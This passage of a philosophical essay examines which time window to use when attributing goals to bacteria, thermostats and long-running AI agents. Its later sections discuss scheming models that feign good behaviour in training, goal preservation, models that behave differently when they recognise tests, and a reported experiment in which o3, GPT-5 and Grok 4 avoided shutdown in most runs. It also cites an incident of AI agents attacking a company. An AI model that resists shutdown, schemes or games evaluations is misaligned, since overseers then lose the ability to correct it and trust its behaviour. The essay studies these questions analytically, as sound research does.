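Albantakis adds that a scientist who measures representation must first choose which features of the world to look for. The measurement then shows what the network's state means to the scientist, but not that the creature uses it. Measuring how far ahead a creature represents would have the same problem. A program trained on an animal's brain activity might predict what the animal will do in ten minutes, but that wouldn't show that the animal looks ten minutes ahead.

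Levin's account of cancer shows how easily one can infer a horizon from an outcome rather than from what the system can detect. He says that healthy cells maintain a body for decades, often far longer than any one cell lives, and that when a cell becomes cancerous, it loses contact with its neighbours and its horizon shrinks to about a year. That is roughly how long the disease may take to kill the patient. A cancer cell probably has no information about events a year away, so this looks like inferring Wells Fargo's horizon from the date of its fines. The loss of contact is better evidence of a shorter horizon, because it limits what the cell can detect. Conversely, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* proposes that cells gain memory and the ability to predict when they join into networks.

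On a strict reading of the proposal, a system must represent a future horizon to have a goal, so the thermostat and probably the bacterium have no goals, and there is no timescale to find. Beni and Friston are less strict. They allow that cooling tea is goal-directed in a basic sense and reserve richer terms for systems that plan. But an observer still needs another way to choose a window for anything that is goal-directed only in the basic sense, and relaxation times are the obvious candidate.

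Levin also denies that a system has to have one primary level. An animal, its organs and its cells can each pursue goals with their own horizons, and those goals can conflict. So even for systems that look ahead, an observer may have to choose which system to study before looking for its horizon.

### The purpose of the person attributing the goal

On the last proposal, the "right" timescale is just whichever one answers the question that someone has a reason to ask. A tenant who wants to know whether the heating will keep the flat warm tonight needs to watch the thermostat for a day or so, while a landlord who wants to know when the boiler will need replacing needs years of repair records.

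Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) seem to support this view in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. Several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

Much of their case concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Each added detail gives a slightly different goal, and the mouse's behaviour may fit them all. Some of the details are about time, as when they ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow still counts as wanting cheese, or whether the mouse would run for cheese that it could only eat later. The argument applies well to these questions about the goal horizon, since the same dash across the floor can fit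 both "eat the cheese now" and "secure the cheese for tonight".

The argument is harder to apply to time windows. Two descriptions of the mouse's goal are hard to separate because they fit the same record, but a ten-second record of a bacterium and a ten-minute record are different evidence. They can support different conclusions without anyone having to choose between rival interpretations of the same facts. The closest Rajcic and Søgaard come to discussing time windows is their remark that behaviour which is optimal at each step needn't be optimal over the whole path. That shows why the window matters, but not that the results are subjective.

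Their general conclusion does apply if we count the window as part of the framework. A finding of goal-directedness then describes a relation between the system and a window, but such a relation can be objective. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and anyone can measure both. Rajcic and Søgaard have other reasons for doubt, such as the difficulty of modelling several agents that respond to one another, but those would remain even if everyone used the same window.

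They also propose to study goal-directed behaviour in simulations by observing features such as persistence under changing conditions, without first assuming a particular goal. This would treat goal-directedness as something that comes before its use in explanation. But a researcher would still have to justify how long the simulation runs.

When we choose a window by purpose, the purpose determines only which question is relevant, so a bad purpose can't change what the evidence supports. An executive at Wells Fargo who wanted to defend the sales targets could have pointed to any successful quarter. The quarterly record did show staff making many sales, but it wasn't evidence that the strategy was good for the bank, whatever the executive's purpose.

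An observer's purpose therefore determines the question, but the length of record needed to answer it depends on the system's relaxation time. The tenant is asking about tonight, and ten minutes of readings from this room and its heater are too few to answer that.

### When two attributions conflict

If each of these proposals gives a different timescale, people who use different proposals will sometimes attribute different goals to the same system. These attributions are often compatible. For example, a thermostat both regulates the temperature over hours and wears out over decades. Two attributions conflict when they predict different actions in the same circumstances.

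| Two attributions | What they predict | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| The particle tends to the shallow well over ten minutes, and to the deep well over two days | A 3 per cent chance of escape in the next ten minutes, and a 99 per cent chance of being in the deep well in two days | No |
| The narrow-gap thermostat holds the room steady today, and destroys its relay within a year | The heater comes on at 19.95°C until the relay fails | No |
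| After 999 steps, the pond policy aims to sustain the stock, or aims for the largest catch by step 1,000 | It takes 5 fish next, or it takes all 100 | Yes |
| A thermostat controls the room, or the heater is stuck at half power | The same average temperature today, and different temperatures in a cold spell | Yes, though today's average doesn't show it |

One physicist can make both statements about the particle, because they come from the same landscape and escape times. The two statements about the pond policy can't both be true, even though both fit the same 999-step record, and adding "over 999 steps" to each wouldn't reconcile them. Only observing the next step or examining how developers trained the policy can decide between them.

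Some disagreements look like conflicts only because someone has left out the timescale. "She wants the 120" and "she wants the 100" predict different choices this evening, but "she prefers the 120 when both payments are weeks away" and "she prefers the 100 when she can have it at once" are compatible. Both attributions are therefore worth stating in full before arguing about them.

The last row of the table shows that comparing what has happened so far isn't enough. Two attributions can match on every action in a quiet week and still differ on what the system would do if something disturbed it. Persistence and plasticity are claims about how a system responds to disturbances, so the two attributions differ about the goal itself, even if a disturbance such as cold weather never comes.

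Dennett accepts a stronger kind of relativity, in which two ways of attributing beliefs to a person might lead to substantially different predictions, with no deeper fact to show which describes the person's real beliefs. This seems possible when both make about the same number of mistakes overall. But whenever they predict different actions, at most one is right, and an observer who keeps count may find that one does better in the circumstances that matter.

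So probably no single timescale is correct for every attribution of a goal, and no fact about the ferry makes the half-hour right and the day wrong. The results still aren't arbitrary, because once an observer has chosen the gradient and the time window, the proportion of *E. coli* cells that finish higher up the gradient than they started is the same for every observer, whatever their purpose.

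## Which time window to use for AI agents that run for months

An observer of *E. coli* can follow one cell, but it is less clear what to follow in an AI agent that runs for months, because the agent's parts last for different lengths of time.

Suppose a company uses an agent for a year to order stock for its warehouse. The agent starts a new session every working day and carries over only a file of its own notes. The agent's developer replaces the underlying model about every three months. Other agents handle deliveries and prices, and exchange messages with it.

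| What persists | How long it lasts here | Record that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| A session | One day | The whole day, or several days if a task runs over |
| The memory file | The year | Several weeks, with a copy of the file from each day |
| The weights | About three months | Many sessions of one model version, some with an empty memory file |
| The group of agents | As long as they work together | All the agents' records, over several rounds of messages |
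| The line of successor models | Many years | Several replacements |

Chen and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse a session with a complete attempt at a task. A session can contain several attempts, and one attempt can span several sessions if the agent's notes survive. If a delivery takes three days, a one-day record might show the agent placing an order and never checking on it, or following up on a delivery it apparently never ordered.

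The memory file can hold a goal that no single session reveals. Suppose the company tells the agent in the first week to keep 50 pallets in stock, and the agent writes this figure in the file. Each morning it reads yesterday's figure, adjusts it slightly and writes it back. Every session looks sensible because the orders match the current figure, but the figure may drift over time. To notice the drift, an observer would need to compare copies of the file from different weeks.

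An agent's weights stay the same in every session until the developer replaces the model. An observer can detect a tendency in the weights about as well from a hundred one-day sessions run in parallel as from a hundred consecutive days, much as short tracks of many bacteria revealed their drift. This works only if the sessions don't share notes. To find out whether a habit comes from the notes or the weights, the observer can give the old notes to a new model and an empty file to the old model.

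A longer record of one agent may not reveal a goal that belongs to a group, because each agent might only pass on a request or complete a small step. In METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hosts AI models, the combined record of many agents showed what single sessions did not.

A goal can also outlast any one model if the developer trains each new version on similar data, gives it the same written instructions or passes on the old notes. But the developer is then responsible for much of the goal's persistence. An observer who follows a goal across versions has changed the system under study, as with the salmon and its descendants, and a goal that survives ten replacements may belong to the developer rather than the models.

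### Why alignment researchers care about far-sightedness

Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require a system to look far ahead, so one that considers only the next few seconds can still have a goal. But people who write about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often expect a goal-directed system to consider long-term effects. Their reason is practical, since several of the dangers they worry about depend on a system having long-term goals.

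Gathering money or influence takes effort now and brings benefits later, so an agent whose goals extend only an hour ahead has little reason to do it. Behaving well in training in order to act differently after deployment makes sense only for a model whose goals cover that later period. Pursuing an imperfect measure of what people want, as Wells Fargo's staff did, also does more damage the longer it continues.

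Training tasks are much shorter than many of the jobs developers want AI systems to do, so a model would have to generalise from short tasks to acquire goals that lie years ahead. People are a precedent, since some devote their lives to events several centuries away even though evolution never selected our ancestors for caring about such events. Developers also have a commercial reason to encourage this generalisation, because a system that runs a company has to consider effects years ahead.

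A process can have large effects over a long time without anyone planning far ahead. Humans spread across the planet because many people each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further, and nobody had to plan centuries ahead. A long record in which an AI system steadily gains influence is therefore weak evidence that the system has long-term goals.

It seems better to leave far-sightedness out of the definition of goal-directedness and report the goal horizon separately. The thermostat then has a goal with a very short horizon, the forester has one with a fifty-year horizon, and nobody has to decide where between them goal-directedness begins. Alignment researchers could still focus mostly on systems with long horizons.

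### Goals that reach past the episode

The end of a training episode is a natural place to divide short horizons from long ones. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might feign good behaviour in training to gain power, distinguishes goals confined to the episode from goals that extend beyond it. A model needs a goal that extends beyond the episode to scheme in this sense, because power it would hold only afterward can't serve a goal confined to the episode.

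Training penalises a beyond-episode goal whenever the goal leads the model to give up reward in the episode for a later benefit. Developers can also deliberately search for situations where this happens. However, such a goal can survive if pursuing it usually earns a high reward anyway. Carlsmith also considers a less direct route to such a goal. A model that has a beyond-episode goal and knows it is in training has a reason to score well, so that training leaves the goal alone. Because training reinforces high scores, it could push a model towards such a goal in the first place.

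In most situations, both kinds of goal lead to the same behaviour, so an observer needs choices in which they conflict to tell them apart. Suppose the developer trained the warehouse agent in five-day episodes, Monday to Friday, and rewarded it for the money it saved within each episode. A conveyor sometimes develops a fault. Repairing it costs 50 and saves 20 a day from the next day onwards.

An agent that cares only about the current week will pay for a repair on Monday, when it saves 80 by Friday, or on Tuesday, when it saves 60. It will refuse from Wednesday on, when the saving falls to 40. After deployment the warehouse no longer resets at the weekend, so an agent that also cares about later weeks will pay on any day. If every fault occurred on a Monday, even a year's record would contain no evidence about which kind of goal the agent has.

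Late repairs would be fairly good evidence of a goal that reaches past the episode. The agent might instead have learned to repair whatever breaks, but in training that rule would have lost 10 per fault on average if faults were equally common on all five days. The goal may still be harmless, because the company may have told the agent to look after the warehouse all year. Refusals are weaker evidence, because a model that suspected it was still in training might refuse a late repair to protect its score.

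A model may resist being shut down even if its goal extends no further than its current task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs and answered more problems. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had asked the models to complete the task and the shutdown would have interrupted it.

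A follow-up by a team at Google DeepMind supports this explanation. The resistance disappeared in three leading models when the team explained how to comply with the shutdown. It also disappeared when the team told the models they were being shut down so they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. That message would have given a model that wanted to survive beyond the task more reason to resist, unless it saw the message as a test.

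### Whether an agent has reason to keep its goal

If an observer finds a goal in one month of an agent's record, can they expect the agent to still have that goal a year later? According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different ultimate goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Proponents usually add that agents will protect their present goals, because an agent that drops a goal is less likely to achieve it.

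Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this last claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but argue that abandoning it doesn't violate means-rationality.

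In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. She didn't fail on either day to take the means to a goal she had, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

The argument is easiest to follow on a "wide-scope" view of rationality. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* describes this as a requirement either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to satisfy it: intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means are necessary. It reports the objection that the three are not equally rational, since giving up the belief seems worse than the other two. That objection does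 little to show that agents must keep their goals.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapted another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic argued that it is irrational for her to decide not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall when she decides and knows she won't get one unless she keeps the goal. Southan and colleagues replied that an agent can be means-rational while setting itself up to fail at a goal, if it will no longer have that goal when the failure occurs.

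The critic seems right about Marian. For the rest of the first day, she intends to paint the wall while knowingly neglecting something the job requires, which is a failure even on the wide-scope view. An agent that dropped its goal the moment it decided to would be a harder case, because it would never have the goal while neglecting the means.

Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that a person can be irrational over a stretch of time without being irrational at any moment in it. An agent that kept changing its goal, like the person who kept switching between medicine and the violin, might be irrational over the year even if Southan and colleagues are right that no single change is irrational.

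Another commenter objected that the argument fits only agents that don't look ahead. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips now, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only the current step has no reason to prefer either action, but one that maximizes paperclips over its whole existence will avoid the goal change, because afterwards it would make no more paperclips.

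A further exchange was about which values an agent uses to judge the future. An agent that uses its present values will normally protect them. One that judges each future moment by whatever values it will have then would want to switch at once to values that are very easy to satisfy. Southan agreed that people might plausibly build AI systems of the first kind, and that these would preserve their goals. But this depends on how people build them, while the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to apply to any likely superintelligence. He also acknowledged that timing was no longer the central issue and that the title came from an earlier version of the argument.

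Thorstad makes a similar point about self-preservation. An action can help an agent achieve one of its goals without serving its goals as a whole. The same applies to keeping a goal. If the warehouse agent also has the goal of doing what the company asks, it has a reason to let the company lower the agent's target from 50 pallets to 40.

An agent that judges the future by its present values has reason to keep those values. If observers knew that an agent did this, they could rely more on a month's record to predict the rest of the year. This is hard to know about a language-model agent, which can also lose a goal by accident, for example when a summary leaves out a rule. For now, observers have to measure whether an agent's goals last.

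### Whether deviations stop growing

One way to measure this is to check whether an agent's departures from its supposed goal keep growing. In the warehouse, suppose the agent makes a random error, typically of about one pallet, each time it copies the stock figure into its notes. One version of the agent never compares the figure with the company's original instruction. Another does, and moves the figure a tenth of the way back towards 50 each day. In both cases,

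tomorrow's deviation = (1 − c) × today's deviation + random error

where c is 0 for the agent that never corrects and 0.1 for the one that does. Each day's error adds 1 to the variance, which is the average squared deviation over many runs. Without correction the variance therefore equals the number of days. With correction, the existing variance shrinks to 0.9², or 81 per cent, each day before the new error adds 1. It stops growing when the 19 per cent that it loses equals the 1 that it gains, at 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

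| Working days | Variance without correction | Variance with 10% correction | Typical deviations, in pallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 2.2 and 1.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.2 | 4.5 and 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 10 and 2.3 |

After five days, the agent that corrects is barely distinguishable from the one that doesn't. If the errors are normally distributed, an observer needs about 85 separate five-day runs to tell them apart, but only two 100-day runs. These figures assume that the observer accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly concluding that a correcting agent doesn't correct, and wants at least an 80 per cent chance of recognising an agent that doesn't.

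An observer with only one run can instead estimate c from how the figure changes after each deviation. For the correcting agent, a 100-day record would give an estimate of about 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With a 20-day record, the standard error would be about 10 points, as large as the correction.

Disturbing the agent is quicker. Suppose someone sets the figure in the notes to 60 and waits ten days. The figure will still be 60 on average if the agent never corrects it, but about 53.5 if it does. An observer who uses the midpoint of these values as the cutoff would be right at least 84 per cent of the time from a single run, and about 99 per cent from the average of five.

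The test needs care in several cases:

- **Slow correction.** If the agent corrects only 1 per cent of the deviation each day, the variance is about 17 after 20 days, which is hard to tell from 20. It eventually levels off near 50. An observer whose record shows continuing growth can rule out fast correction but not slow correction.
- **The same drift in every run.** If every run's figure rises by a tenth of a pallet a day, all the runs will be 10 pallets too high after 100 days, although they still agree with one another. The observer should therefore measure deviations from the supposed goal and not from the average of the runs. With 10 per cent correction, the same upward push would leave the figure only one pallet too high.
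- **A different goal.** An agent that always returns to 55 pallets has deviations that stop growing, but it is not pursuing the goal of 50. The observer has to report where the figure settles as well as how widely it varies.
- **A sudden loss.** An agent can correct small errors for 99 days and then lose the instruction to a summary on the hundredth, with no warning in the earlier deviations.

### Reporting a profile over several windows

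None of the five proposals for a preferred timescale gave a single window that suits every goal attribution. For a long-running agent, it seems more useful to report what the evidence supports over each of several windows. Suppose the warehouse agent never corrects the figure in its notes, but a manager resets that figure to 50 at a review every three months. The agent's profile might look like this.

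| Time window | Supposed goal | Typical deviation by the end | Recovery from a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | Order up to the figure in the notes | Under 1 pallet | Within an hour |
| Four weeks | Keep 50 pallets in stock | 4.5 pallets and growing | None |
| Just under three months | Keep 50 pallets in stock | 8 pallets and growing | None |
| One year | Keep 50 pallets in stock | About 8 pallets before each review, with no further growth | At the next review |

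An observer who watched the agent for one day would judge it reliable, while one who watched for just under three months would conclude that it had strayed from its goal. Over the full year, regulation again looks successful, but it comes from the agent and the manager together. From the whole profile, the company can see that the agent follows its notes well, doesn't keep them accurate and depends on the reviews. Each row should also specify which model version and agents it covers, how often the observer took readings, and whether the memory file carried over.

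The main drawback of a long window is that testing takes longer. A three-month window takes three months to observe unless the developer can simulate the warehouse faster, and by then a new model may have replaced the one under test. Longer windows also provide fewer records. A year with about 250 working days provides about 250 one-day records, a dozen four-week records and one year-long record. The company would also have to store months of messages, some of which may contain private information about customers and staff.

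Checking several windows also increases the chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent. The figure would be lower here because the windows overlap. An observer should choose the windows before seeing the results, since a developer choosing afterwards might publish only the result that looks best.

A profile can still miss a goal that affects behaviour only after the longest window, like the pond policy's plan to take every fish on the last step, or one that depends on circumstances that never arose, such as a conveyor fault on a Thursday. A model that recognises the disturbances as tests might also recover from them but behave differently at other times. More windows wouldn't solve these problems. The observer would need to create the missing circumstances, preferably in ways that the agent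 can't distinguish from ordinary work, or examine how the developer trained the model.
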